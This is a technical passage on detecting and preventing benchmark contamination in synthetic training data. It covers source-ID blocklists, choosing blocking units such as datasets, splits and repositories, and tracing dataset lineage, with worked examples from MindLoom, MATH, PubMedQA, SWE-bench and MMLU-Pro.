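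### How failures show in the counts

When something goes wrong, a source filter usually drops fewer items instead of stopping with an error. The first row of this table gives MindLoom's published counts, and the other rows show hypothetical failures in the same run.

| Case | AIME 2025 dropped | SciBench dropped | HLE dropped | Set aside | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published run | 3 | 188 | 388 | 0 | 10,854 |
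| HLE records lose their IDs, and the filter keeps blanks | 3 | 188 | 0 | 0 | 11,242 |
| HLE records lose their IDs, and the filter sets blanks aside | 3 | 188 | 0 | 388 | 10,854 |
| AIME 2025 enters the pool under another name | 0 | 188 | 388 | 0 | 10,857 |
| Someone adds 1,000 records from an earlier run after filtering | 3 | 188 | 388 | 0 | 11,854 |

Source IDs often disappear in format conversion. MindLoom's training examples are three-message conversations containing the question and its solution. A converter that writes only the messages discards the source ID, so either the filter has to run before conversion, as MindLoom's does, or the converter has to store the ID next to the messages. *TRACE* (2026), a synthetic dataset on behaviour therapy, stores it in a separate block and reports a filled provenance field for all 2,999 examples. This coverage check is worth running after every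 conversion. It does not show that the values are right, but a count per source would reveal whether a script had filled the field with the same default everywhere.

The second row of the table shows why the total is a poor guide. If the filter missed every HLE record, it would still report 191 dropped records and a retention rate of 98.3%, which looks normal. Counting dropped records by source would reveal the failure, because the HLE count would be zero. HLE supplied 4.3% of the corpus, so it should supply very roughly 490 of the 11,433 generated records. The actual number was 388.

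Dataset names are a less obvious problem. MindLoom blocks AIME 2025 as "opencompassAIME2025", which looks like an address on the hosting site Hugging Face with the slash removed. Huang and colleagues list the same competition as "math-ai/aime25". If a pool contains both copies and the blocklist includes only one, the other passes the filter. Li and colleagues found so many informal names that they added a step to convert them to the full Hugging Face form, an organisation followed by a dataset name.

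Names also change over time. Hugging Face redirects the old address of a renamed repository to the new one, according to a forum reply to Wang in *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*. A download script with the old name therefore keeps working, and nothing alerts the developer that the pool and the blocklist now use different names. A name can also stay the same while the contents change. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url?*, patrickramos describes renaming a repository, deleting it and then creating a new one under the original name. The source version and the hash would show such a change, and the number of problems might too.

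With a small benchmark, the developer can't spot a naming problem from the generated counts. AIME 2025 yielded only three records, so a count of zero would look like chance. The seed pool is a better place to check because it should still contain all 30 of the benchmark's problems. Before generation, the developer can print every source ID in the pool with its number of problems and confirm that each blocklist entry matches at least one ID. If an entry has no match, the pool either doesn't contain that benchmark or lists it under another name.

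Merged and resumed runs can bring in records that have not been through the filter. When MindLoom resumes an interrupted run, it skips questions that already have an output. Of the 8,322 starting questions, 807 produced nothing in the main run, which Shen and colleagues attribute to such skipping or to processing failures. A failed question has no output, but a skipped question may have one in an older file, which also needs filtering if it is later added to the training data. In the table's last row, the kept and dropped records add up to 12,433, although only 11,433 went into the filter.

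Merging can also attach the wrong source to an item. If two runs both number their questions from 1, there are two question 57s, and a program that looks up sources by number may give a benchmark item the label of a harmless one. Depending on how the program handles repeats, the merged file may have more rows than the original or fewer distinct IDs than rows. *TRACE* checks for the second problem by confirming that no example ID occurs twice, within or across its splits. Including the run ID in each item ID prevents the collision.

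## Choosing what to block: dataset, split, item, document or repository

A blocklist entry can name a whole benchmark dataset, one of its splits, or a single question. It can also name material that the benchmark's makers drew on, such as a journal article or a code repository. Blocking larger units removes more training data but leaves fewer items closely related to the test questions.

### Whole datasets

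MindLoom's blocklist covers three whole datasets: HLE, SciBench and AIME 2025. No part of them is safe to keep, because the corpus contains exactly as many problems from each dataset as its test has items.

A blocklist entry for a whole dataset uses only the source ID from the provenance record, so it still catches items derived from a benchmark after a conversion script has lost the item numbers or someone has corrected the wording of a question.

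The drawback appears when the benchmark is a small sample of something larger. MATH-500 is 500 of the 12,500 problems in MATH, and MindLoom's corpus lists all its MATH problems under one name. An entry for "MATH-500" would therefore match nothing, while an entry for MATH would remove all 876 training examples made from it, or 9.5% of the file. The loss is worse for a mathematics model than that share suggests, because MATH accounts for three quarters of the file's 1,170 examples seeded from MATH, OlympiadBench, MiniF2F, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

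The same blocklist entry can remove much more data in another pipeline. As a baseline, Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 solve the original problems and collected 40,937 solutions, of which 24.2% (about 9,900) are to MATH problems. MATH's share of the MindLoom file is lower, probably because the MindLoom pipeline discards problems that DeepSeek solves at every attempt, and MATH is easier than most of the corpus.

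Annual contests are the easiest case because each year's exam can be a separate dataset. MindLoom blocks AIME 2025 but keeps four examples seeded from AIME 2024 and ten from AMC 2023.

### Splits, and the two training splits of MATH

Many datasets have a training split and a test split. If each provenance record names the split, a developer can block only the test split and keep the data intended for training. But a split's name can refer to different sets of problems at different times, as it does for MATH.

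Shen and colleagues write that their 10,114 MATH problems come from "the training split", and that they also removed the 500 questions of MATH-500. MATH has had two training splits:

| Version | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original release (2021) | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Re-split that created MATH-500 (2023) | 12,000 | 500 |

Researchers at OpenAI made the second version to get more training problems. They moved 4,500 of the original test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, as the test set.

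MindLoom's count of 10,114 records matches neither version. If the records are distinct problems, at least 2,614 must come from the original test part, because the original training part has only 7,500. They could all come from the later training part, with 1,886 of its problems missing. The reason for removing the 500 questions is also unclear, since neither training part contains them. Perhaps the corpus began as a copy of MATH with both parts merged, and a loader then dropped some problems for another reason, such as answers that are hard to check.

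This ambiguity does limited harm to the MATH-500 score that Shen and colleagues report, because those 500 questions are excluded from the corpus whichever split they used. However, the corpus probably still contains thousands of other problems from the original MATH test set, and training on a benchmark's other items can raise the score on it.

The ambiguity would matter more to a team that trained on MindLoom's examples and reported a score on the original 5,000-question test. At least 26% of MindLoom's MATH problems would count as test questions under that split. If the generated examples have the same mix, at least 226 of the 876 descend from test questions. If the examples were labeled only with the dataset's name, the team could not tell which ones these were and would have to drop all 876.

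A safer blocklist defines the split by its contents, using hashes of the test questions. The developer should also compare the number of problems in the pool with the published size of the split. For MATH, that comparison rules out the original training split as the only source.

Even a correctly identified training split can contain items that closely resemble test items. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, removed training samples that shared a run of 13 words with a test question, after stripping out irrelevant punctuation and symbols. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), they also found that some existing training sets, such as the training part of MATH, contain "a significant proportion" of problems whose concepts or structures closely resemble those of test problems. They excluded these problems too, although the benchmark's makers had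 released them for training.

This affects any pipeline that takes its seeds only from official training splits, as NVIDIA's OpenMathInstruct-2 does for mathematics. No test question becomes a seed, so a source filter has nothing to drop. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that the MATH training problem about three-digit multiples of 11 has a near-duplicate in the test split. If that training problem is the seed, a generator model that rewords it could easily produce the test question, and the provenance record would correctly list an approved source.

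### Single items

MindLoom blocks by item when it removes the 500 MATH-500 questions. This excludes at most 500 problems, while blocking the whole dataset would have excluded more than 10,000. The three dataset entries act later, on generated records, whereas Shen and colleagues describe removing the 500 questions from the reference corpus itself. If they did so before extracting the thought modes, no reasoning step in MindLoom's bank comes from a MATH-500 question, though some come from HLE and SciBench questions.

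Item-level blocking depends on matching each question correctly. Question numbers are reliable only within one copy of a dataset; for example, question 57 of MATH-500 is not problem 57 of MATH. The developer usually has to compare hashes of the cleaned text instead, which can miss a match if two copies typeset a formula differently. A missed question stays in the pool and can seed any number of new problems. Counting the matches helps detect these misses. If the pool contains all of MATH, the MATH-500 blocklist should match 500 problems, so a total of 480 means that 20 test questions remain.

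A more basic weakness of item-level blocking is that the questions most similar to a test question are often in the same dataset. Suppose the invented bakery benchmark contains several questions written from one template, and a developer uses only some of them as a test. Blocking the bakery question leaves the version with 15 trays of 32 rolls in the seed pool. Item-level blocking therefore suits datasets whose questions are largely independent. For templated questions, the developer should block every question made from the template.

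### Source documents

Some benchmark makers write their questions from published documents. Training data that includes one of these documents can contain the answer without the question. Blocking the benchmark's own dataset doesn't remove the document, because it entered the pool from a library or archive and has a different source ID.

PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, takes each question from the title of an article in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. The model under test reads the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe, and the missing conclusion determines the right answer. A model trained on the title and full abstract has seen the question, the passage and the conclusion. Questions in BioASQ, another biomedical test, are also linked to particular PubMed articles.

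Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, drop every record whose PubMed ID or DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) appears in the source lists of either benchmark. Because they check both identifiers, one entry can remove both an article's abstract and its full text, which the pool may hold as separate records.

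The filtered pool consists of about 30 million abstracts and articles for continued pretraining, in which a model is trained further on next-token prediction using text from a single field. The same method can be applied to synthetic fine-tuning data. If a generator model writes questions from abstracts, each question can carry its abstract's PubMed ID as a source ID and be checked against the same list. Filtering may be even more necessary here, because a question written from an abstract is likely to be about the abstract's main finding, as PubMedQA questions are.

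The filter removed 298,142 documents, or 0.99% of the pool. The PubMedQA list has about 273,500 IDs, although only 1,000 of the benchmark's questions have expert labels and the rest are unlabelled or machine-generated. Listing only the articles behind those 1,000 questions would have been enough for the expert-labelled test. But the pool is large enough that losing the extra documents matters little, and the longer list still works if someone later evaluates on a different subset.

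Zhao and colleagues then searched the remaining documents for any run of 13 words shared with an evaluation question, its context or its answer. This removed another 412,905 documents, more than the blocklist had. Some of the matches may be stock phrases, and the search covered every evaluation set, so the extra documents are not all failures of the blocklist. But a review that quotes a listed article has its own PubMed ID, so only comparing the texts can find it.

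The medical tests MedQA and MedMCQA have no source articles to block, because their questions come from licensing and entrance exams. Zhao and colleagues score their larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on both tests and on PubMedQA, which allows a rough check. After training on the selected documents, the model gained 4.9 points on MedQA, 4.1 on MedMCQA and 4.3 on PubMedQA. If leaked abstracts had produced much of the PubMedQA gain, it would probably have been clearly larger than the other two. This is only weak evidence about the blocklist, because they did not train a model on the unfiltered pool for comparison.

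### Code repositories

SWE-bench, a standard test for AI coding agents, takes its tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. The agent receives the code as it was before a fix, together with a user's description of the problem (an issue), and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators have checked. Three repositories supply 350 of them: the web framework Django (231), the algebra library Sympy (75) and the documentation tool Sphinx (44).

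One repository can yield many tasks because every past fix that came with a test is a candidate, and a large project has years of fixes. The tasks are related because they share most of the code. An agent that has solved one Django task has seen how the project arranges its files, which helper functions exist and how its developers write tests, all of which helps with the next one. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) group tasks by project version when they collect them automatically for *SWE-rebench*, because the tasks in a group can often run in the same installed environment. Their 21,336 tasks come from 3,468 repositories, about six per repository.

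A developer could block the tested issues, the tested commits (saved states of the code) or the whole repository. Blocking an issue removes one task, and so does blocking a commit, since every SWE-bench task starts from a different commit. Only blocking the whole repository also removes related tasks. Together, the repository name and starting commit are still useful for finding the same task in two training collections.

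Blocking whole repositories removes surprisingly little data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a training corpus made from pull requests (proposed changes to a repository, with their discussion). A language model added summaries and rewrote uninformative descriptions. The developers removed every pull request from the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, and the Python part of the corpus still has six million pull requests from about 740,000 repositories. Even if the 12 tested repositories had supplied 20,000 usable pull requests each, removing them would have shrunk that part by only about 4%. The best model trained with this corpus solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, the highest score at the time among open training recipes that use such agents with models of its size.

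Repository names are no more reliable than dataset names. Anyone can copy a repository under a new name (a fork), and some projects include another project's code in their own folders. Forks keep the identifiers of the commits they share with the original, so comparing commit identifiers can reveal forks that comparing names would miss. Code pasted into another project doesn't keep those identifiers, so this check can't trace it.

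### What excluding the tested repositories is worth

The value of a repository-level block depends on how much a model gains from synthetic data about the tested repositories. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in *SERA*, where they aimed to specialise a coding agent for one codebase, as a company might for its private code. They used the repositories in SWE-bench Verified because tests for them already exist.

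Their pipeline gives a stronger teacher model a randomly chosen function and a vague prompt that something is wrong with it. The teacher makes a change and describes it as a pull request. It then starts again from the original code and tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. The student model, Qwen 3-32B, trains on records of both attempts. For each repository, the researchers generated data from five commits evenly spaced between the first and last in the benchmark. This gave 46,000 to 54,000 records per repository, of which they used 8,000.

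An item-level filter would pass nearly all of this data, because none of the generated tasks is a benchmark task. The table shows the share of benchmark tasks that the student solved after training on different data, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Training data | Django tasks | Sympy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 general records | 45.6% | 48.9% |
| 8,000 records from the tested repository, no length filter | 49.9% | 46.7% |
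| 8,000 records from the tested repository, long changes removed | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| 4,000 Django and 4,000 Sympy records | 50.1% | 46.2% |

The Django result is fairly solid. Data from Django raised the score by 4.3 points without the length filter and by 6.6 with it, while repeated evaluations typically varied by one or two points. In a separate comparison of mixtures, the student matched its teacher with about 8,000 records of Django data alone, but did not match it even with 16,000 records of general data.

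The Sympy result is much less clear. Data from the repository helped only after the researchers removed changes of more than 40 lines. Without that filter, the score was lower than with general data. They tried three filter settings for each repository and highlight the best of the three scores on the same benchmark tasks, so the highlighted scores are probably somewhat too high. The 2.2-point lead on Sympy amounts to fewer than two of its 75 tasks.

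Weighting the differences by each repository's share of SWE-bench Verified gives a rough value for the exclusion. Django makes up 46.2% of the tasks and Sympy 15%. With the best filters, the effect on the total score is

0.462 × 6.6 + 0.15 × 2.2 ≈ 3.4 points.

Without the length filter it is

0.462 × 4.3 − 0.15 × 2.2 ≈ 1.7 points.

The mixed training set in the last row also gives about 1.7 points. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues note that improvements in coding-agent research are typically one to three points. A developer could therefore gain as much from training on the tested repositories as from a typical new method.

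The estimate applies to one student model and at most 8,000 records per repository. It also leaves out the effect of the student's original training. The researchers point out that Qwen 3's original training data probably included these public repositories, so even the model fine-tuned on general data would have had earlier exposure to Django. A source filter on the fine-tuning data can't remove that exposure.

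Whether the Django gain is a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. The specialised agent really is better for a team that maintains Django. But the gain is misleading if readers take SWE-bench Verified as a measure of how well an agent will work on code it hasn't trained on, which is how most comparisons between agents use it.

A repository-level block that checks only the seed would miss benchmark text elsewhere in the prompt. In the SERA pipeline, the teacher's prompt for writing a pull-request description includes a sample description from SWE-bench Verified to show the format, even when the seed comes from an unrelated repository. This probably reveals little, since the new description is about a different change. A developer who wants to exclude such text has to apply the blocklist to everything in the prompt, using the provenance field for parents and their roles.

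### Matching the unit to the benchmark

A developer can start with the largest unit that covers the benchmark and count how much data blocking it would remove. If the loss is small, as it was for the PubMed articles, there is little reason to use a smaller unit. If the loss is large, as for MATH in a mathematics pool, the developer can block a smaller unit and search the remaining text for items related to the test questions.

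| Type of benchmark | Unit to block | Examples | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset used entirely as a test | Whole dataset | HLE, SciBench | Copies under another name |
| Annual contest | That year's paper | AIME 2025 | Older problems that the contest reused |
| Dataset with an official test split | Test split, defined by a list of its questions | Original MATH test | Near twins in the training split |
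| Small sample of a larger dataset | The sampled questions, or the whole dataset if the pool can spare it | MATH-500 | Similar questions in the rest of the dataset |
| Questions written from published documents | Every document in the benchmark's source lists, plus the benchmark's own dataset | PubMedQA, BioASQ | Other documents that quote or restate the same findings |
| Exam questions with no source documents | Whole dataset, or its test split | MedQA, MedMCQA | The same questions in study materials |
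| Tasks taken from code repositories | Whole repository, including known forks | SWE-bench Verified | Code pasted into other projects |

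## Finding ancestors that the seed's ID does not show

A source filter checks which dataset supplied an item's seed, but the item may have other ancestors. The dataset may include questions taken from an older benchmark, or the generator model may have drawn on material besides the seed. Benchmark material can then enter the training file under an approved source ID, even if that ID is correct and the blocklist names every benchmark it should.

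### Benchmarks inside other datasets

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started with questions from an older test, MMLU, and added others from a science website, TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem) and SciBench. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write wrong answers for the multiple-choice format, so a SciBench question in MMLU-Pro is much the same problem with up to ten options added.

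MindLoom blocks SciBench but keeps MMLU-Pro, which supplies 916 of its 9,230 training examples. Wang and colleagues give the origin of their questions by subject, which shows how much of SciBench comes in this way:

| Subject in MMLU-Pro | Questions | From SciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 161 (11.9%) |
| Physics | 1,299 | 167 (12.9%) |
| Chemistry | 1,132 | 213 (18.8%) |
| The other 11 subjects | 8,250 | 0 |
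| Total | 12,032 | 541 (4.5%) |

The 541 questions are a small part of MMLU-Pro, but MindLoom's corpus lists only 692 SciBench problems, so up to 78% of those have a second copy in MMLU-Pro. These copies are almost certainly all in MindLoom's seed pool, because Shen and colleagues apparently loaded the whole MMLU-Pro dataset. The pool contains 12,102 MMLU-Pro problems, which matches the test questions plus the 70 worked examples that come with them (five for each of the 14 subjects).

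If MindLoom's 916 examples are a proportional sample of MMLU-Pro, the number that descend from SciBench is about

916 × 541 / 12,032 ≈ 41.

This is an inference from two papers, and the actual overlap is unmeasured. The true number could well be higher, because MindLoom selects for difficulty and SciBench problems are hard. The 692 problems labelled as SciBench led to 188 generated records, of which about 160 would have passed the final check for a correct solution. That is 0.23 examples per problem, compared with 0.08 for MMLU-Pro as a whole. At the SciBench rate, the 541 copies in MMLU-Pro would have produced about 125 examples. The answer options probably make the copies somewhat easier, which would lower that number.

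Some of these examples may be very close to the test. If fallbacks are as common among the 41 as in MindLoom's whole pool, 10 to 14 of them still contain the simplified or original question.

The inherited questions don't necessarily favour MindLoom over competing methods. MMLU-Pro also supplies 21.5% of the DeepSeek V3.2 solutions that Shen and colleagues use as a baseline, so a random sample of 9,230 solutions would include about 89 SciBench questions, nearly in their original wording. Training on this baseline did not consistently improve SciBench scores. The trained models scored slightly below the untrained ones for both sizes of Qwen3, but well above them for both sizes of Qwen3.5, where other training sets also brought large gains.

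MATH-500 may have entered MindLoom's training data in the same way. The MATH records no longer include the MATH-500 questions, but two other datasets in the corpus also contain MATH problems.

One of these is AGIEval, a benchmark made from exams such as the SAT and the Chinese college entrance exam. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) took its competition mathematics from MATH and cut that part down to 1,000 problems. MindLoom's corpus contains exactly 1,000 AGIEval records, and Shen and colleagues write that these do not overlap with any of their test benchmarks. They don't say which 1,000 of AGIEval's 8,062 questions they used. If they used the MATH part, and Zhong and colleagues drew it from the original MATH test set, about 100 of the records would be MATH-500 questions. But AGIEval also has two sets of 1,000 Chinese law questions, and if they used one of those, there would be no overlap.

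MiniF2F is better documented. It contains 488 problems for programs that write computer-checkable proofs. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) reports that 260 of them come from MATH, and *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) adds that all 260 are from the test split. Since MATH-500 is a random tenth of the original test split, MiniF2F should contain about 26 MATH-500 questions. MindLoom has 33 training examples seeded from MiniF2F, so about two of them probably descend from MATH-500.

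| Dataset that MindLoom keeps | Test benchmark inside it | Training examples | Estimated number descended from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | SciBench | 916 | 41, perhaps up to 125 |
| AGIEval | MATH-500 | 53 | 0 to 5 |
| MiniF2F | MATH-500 | 33 | 2 |

The numbers for MATH-500 are too small to matter much, but MiniF2F shows why searching for the test's wording can't replace this kind of tracing. Its problems are theorems in a formal language, and when the original question asks for a value, Zheng and colleagues put that value into the theorem. The bakery question would become the task of proving that 18 × 24 − 5/6 × 18 × 24 = 72, which reveals the answer without sharing a sentence with the original.

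*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* handled the problem correctly when it added training problems for a model that would be tested on MiniF2F. MiniF2F takes its MATH problems from the test split, so the paper took 25 problems from the training split. It then checked the origin and statement of every new problem by hand to confirm that none was in MiniF2F.

### Items with more than one parent

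A MindLoom item combines a seed with up to three thought modes, but the filter that Shen and colleagues describe traces only the seed. If a thought mode comes from an HLE problem and the seed comes from SuperGPQA, the item passes the filter.

Let p be the share of thought modes that come from blocked benchmarks. If MindLoom picked its modes independently of one another, an item with k modes would have at least one blocked parent with probability

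1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The value of p is unpublished, but 5% is a reasonable guess because 5.1% of the generated records came from blocked benchmarks. At that value, the chance that an item has a blocked parent is 5% with one mode, 10% with two, and 14% with three.

MindLoom successfully added a mode to a question 8,614 times. If 5% of those modes came from blocked benchmarks, about 430 outputs received such a mode directly, and later versions of those questions inherited it. For comparison, the seed filter removed 579 records.

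MindLoom retrieves modes that suit the question rather than picking them independently. For a physics seed, it mostly retrieves modes from physics and mathematics, including those from SciBench, but it rarely retrieves these for a law seed. The blocked parents are therefore probably concentrated in the items that most resemble the test questions.

A thought mode usually reveals less than a copied question because it describes one added requirement and includes neither the complete question nor its final answer. MindLoom extracts almost four modes from the average problem, so each covers only part of the reasoning. In one published example, the seed was a finance question about the risk-free interest rate, and one of the modes came from a problem about calibrating a photoresistor (a light-sensitive electrical component). The finance question took from that problem the need to set up and solve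 two linear equations. A model that learns to solve the finance question has practised that step but learned nothing about photoresistors. The two problems are not duplicates by the test that Spiesberger and colleagues use.

The exceptions come from the part of a thought mode that records specific values. For the problem about the area of a region in polar coordinates, the extracted mode lists the bounds 1 to 2 for the radius and 0 to π/2 for the angle, and includes an instruction to ask for the integral from those bounds. This is nearly the entire original question, so MindLoom could recreate it by adding the mode to another calculus seed.

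The worst case combines a blocked mode with an inherited question. Suppose the corpus contains a SciBench problem twice, once labeled as SciBench and once as MMLU-Pro. MindLoom extracts thought modes from both copies, then uses the simplified MMLU-Pro copy as a seed and searches for modes that fit it. The modes from the SciBench copy fit extremely well because they were extracted from the same problem. Adding them back would rebuild most of the test question, but the seed's source ID would still be MMLU-Pro.

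### Checking every ancestor

Recording all of an item's parents and following them back as far as the records go can reveal ancestors that the seed's ID does not show. These records form a lineage graph, in which each node is a dataset, problem, thought mode or generated item, and each arrow leads from a parent to something made from it. The filter drops any item with an ancestor on the blocklist.

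Here is a small invented graph with two blocked problems, S17 from SciBench and H8 from HLE:

```
S17 (SciBench, blocked)       --> A
S17                           --> M402 (copy in MMLU-Pro) --> B
H8 (HLE, blocked)             --> t1 (thought mode)       --> C
G5 (SuperGPQA)                --> C
G5                            --> t2 (thought mode)       --> B, D
M911 (MMLU-Pro, from MMLU)    --> D
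C                             --> E (later rewrite of C)
```

| Item | Source ID of the seed | Blocked ancestor | Seed-only filter | Filter on all ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SciBench | S17 | Drops | Drops |
| B | MMLU-Pro | S17, through M402 | Keeps | Drops |
| C | SuperGPQA | H8, through t1 | Keeps | Drops |
| D | MMLU-Pro | None | Keeps | Keeps |
| E | SuperGPQA, copied from C | H8, through C and t1 | Keeps | Drops |

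Items B and D have the same source ID, so a blocklist of seed datasets can't remove one and keep the other. Filtering with the graph can, because the graph records where each MMLU-Pro question came from. The search can't stop at direct parents, because item E's only parent is C, and C's source ID doesn't show a link to HLE.

In code, the easiest method is to give every node a set of source IDs instead of a single one. A new item receives all of the IDs in its parents' sets:

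```
# when loading a problem
problem.ancestors = {problem.source_id} + known_origins(problem)

# when generating an item
child.ancestors = union of parent.ancestors for every parent

# when filtering
if any parent is missing from the record:  set_aside.add(item)
elif child.ancestors overlaps blocklist:   dropped.add(item)
else:                                      kept.add(item)
```

The sets are enough to decide whether to drop an item. The developer should still store the individual links, because they show how the blocked material got in and how much of it the item might contain.

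The hard part is writing the function `known_origins`, which has to return SciBench for M402 and MMLU for M911. For MMLU-Pro this takes little work because the published dataset has a field with each question's source. The loader needs to save that field along with the question and answer, because the source ID "MMLU-Pro" alone isn't enough to recover it later.

The thought modes are also easy to trace, because MindLoom stores the ID of every mode it selects for an item and each mode came from a known problem. Shen and colleagues could apply the stricter rule to their existing records without regenerating any items. If 5% of the 32,269 modes were blocked, removing them before generation would take out about 1,600. This also requires `known_origins`, since some of the modes labelled MMLU-Pro come from SciBench questions.

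### Rebuilding lineage from documentation

A developer can record lineage within a pipeline as it runs, but has to reconstruct it for public datasets that other people built. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues automate this reconstruction with a group of language-model agents, each with one narrow task.

The process starts with a dataset on Hugging Face. A first agent reads its description page and finds links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents fetch these documents and strip out irrelevant material. Several tracing agents then work in parallel to identify the datasets that went into the starting dataset. They are instructed to ignore datasets that the documents mention only as tests or comparisons. This matters because a typical paper names many benchmarks that its training data doesn't contain.

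A final agent merges the answers and discards links that lack evidence or have impossible dates, such as a source released after the dataset supposedly made from it. People review low-confidence links. Every source found this way joins the queue and goes through the same steps. The search stops at datasets that have no known source or date from before 2020.

Li and colleagues started from 83 widely used datasets and built a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets have the deepest ancestry, with an average depth of 2.92 compared with 1.05 for general-purpose data. The developers of 19 datasets in the graph drew directly on MATH. The graph is online at OpenDataArena, a platform for comparing the value of fine-tuning datasets. A developer can look up a dataset there before adding it to a seed pool.

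Caco-1.3M, a mathematics training set, is the clearest example of inherited contamination. It contains 1,672 of the 4,406 olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, or 37.95%. These problems came from two collections used to build the training set, which contain 79% and 58% of Omni-MATH; the benchmark itself was not added directly. If the records named only the two collections, a blocklist entry for Omni-MATH would remove none of the problems.

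Li and colleagues report leakage from five benchmarks in 19 datasets, but their detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs that cover 15 datasets, because some datasets contain questions from several benchmarks. For example, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains questions from Omni-MATH, TheoremQA and LiveCodeBench.

They claim that tracing lineage has several advantages over scanning the text. Comparing the ancestors of two datasets takes far less work than comparing millions of examples. Lineage can also connect a dataset to its origins after rewriting has removed any similarity in wording. When a benchmark turns up in one dataset, the graph shows where it entered and which other datasets may have inherited it.

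The Caco-1.3M case supports the last of these claims well, but the evidence for the others is weaker. Li and colleagues used the graph to decide where to look for leakage, but to measure it they still had to search the training data for exact copies of the benchmark questions. An exact search misses reworded questions, so the published rates are probably too low, and they don't show whether the graph finds contamination that rewriting has hidden.

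The graph is also only as complete as the documentation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't recover a source that a dataset's creators failed to report or deliberately concealed. Even honest documentation can be too vague. If a description says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents have to infer how, and they may label the link as direct inclusion by default. Similarly, the AGIEval paper names MATH as a source but doesn't specify which split the problems came from.

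One published result suggests a missing link. Both paths from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT go through Light-R1-SFTData, but the exact search found 122 Omni-MATH questions in Light-R1-SFTData and 214 in Fast-Math-R1-SFT. At least 92 questions therefore came by another route, unless the search missed them in Light-R1-SFTData because they were formatted differently.

If a link is missing from the graph, a filter that checks all ancestors behaves like one that checks only the seed, and the counts do not show the difference. Finding no blocked ancestor therefore does not prove that none exists. The graph also leaves out anything the generator model memorized during training.

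### When the rule removes too much

Dropping an item because of any blocked ancestor can waste a lot of harmless data, especially if the graph connects whole datasets. A path from a benchmark to a training set shows only that benchmark questions could have come along. The results of Li and colleagues make it possible to count how often they did:

| Benchmark | Datasets traced to it | Of these, datasets with reported exact copies |
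|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 9 | 8 |
| TheoremQA | 11 | 6 |
| SciBench | 9 | 2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 2 |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 19 |

A rule that rejects every dataset traced to SciBench would reject nine, only two of which have known copies of its questions. The other seven may contain reworded questions that the exact search missed, or their makers may have happened to select no examples from SciBench.

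We can't tell from the ancestry alone which of these happened. OpenHermes-2.5 contains exact copies of 498 TheoremQA questions and 456 SciBench questions, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled draws on it. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains 371 of the TheoremQA questions but has no reported copies from SciBench, although the traced path is the same for both benchmarks.

The problem grows with the number of sources. If 5% of all datasets contained material from a blocked benchmark, a collection built from 19 independent sources, as many as OpenHermes-2.5 has, would have a

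1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

chance of including at least one of them. Large mixed collections would mostly fail the test, even if blocked material made up a tiny part of each.

More detailed records solve much of this. MindLoom has 916 examples seeded from MMLU-Pro, and an estimated 41 of them need to be removed. If the records name only the dataset, the developer has to drop all 916. If they also include the subject, the developer can drop only the mathematics, physics and chemistry examples, which would be about 288 under proportional sampling. If they include the origin of each question, the developer can drop just the 41.

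Recording how a child was made from its parent also helps. Li and colleagues distinguish five kinds of link, which differ in how much of the parent the child keeps. The table lists these five, two more from MindLoom, and a suggested treatment for each.

| Link from a blocked parent | What the child receives | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inclusion of a dataset or part of it | The question itself, if it is in the selected part | Drop the copied questions |
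| New solution to the same question | The whole question | Drop |
| Rewritten or extended question | Usually most of the question | Drop |
| Several problems combined into one | At least part of each problem | Drop |
| New question generated from the old one | Anything from the topic to nearly the whole question | Drop, or compare the texts if the loss is large |
| Borrowed thought mode | One reasoning step, sometimes with specific values | Drop if the loss is small, otherwise compare the texts |
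| Use of a model trained on the parent | An influence on which material the pipeline selects | Keep, and disclose it |

The last row is necessary because there is no obvious point at which an influence on an item stops counting as an ancestor. MindLoom's retrieval model, trained partly on thought modes from HLE and SciBench, helped to choose the modes for every generated item. If that made the benchmarks ancestors, the filter would have to remove the entire dataset except for the fallbacks. A practical rule has to trace only the text that went into an item and ignore weaker influences, although these can still shift the training data towards the test.

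Exempting thought modes altogether would be too lenient for MindLoom, because dropping every item with a blocked mode would remove at most about 14% of the items with three modes and a smaller share of the others. SuperGPQA has plenty of seeds for replacements.

Li and colleagues recommend a much stricter policy, under which developers exclude a benchmark's questions from training data even if they don't plan to report a score on it, because someone else may build on the data and report one. This would protect later users, but it would leave little of MindLoom, because two benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, supply 79% of its training file.

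An easier way to protect later users is to publish each example's full set of ancestors, including those of its thought modes, so that other teams can apply their own blocklists.

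## Searching the text for what source IDs miss

A source filter keeps the theatre problem because the problem's record lists a textbook as its source. It also keeps a SciBench question that came in through MMLU-Pro, unless someone recorded that link. Content matching can find both because it compares the training text with the test questions, regardless of source. Developers usually clean the texts, count shared word sequences, compare meanings with an embedding model, and have a language model judge the closest pairs.

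### Cleaning the text

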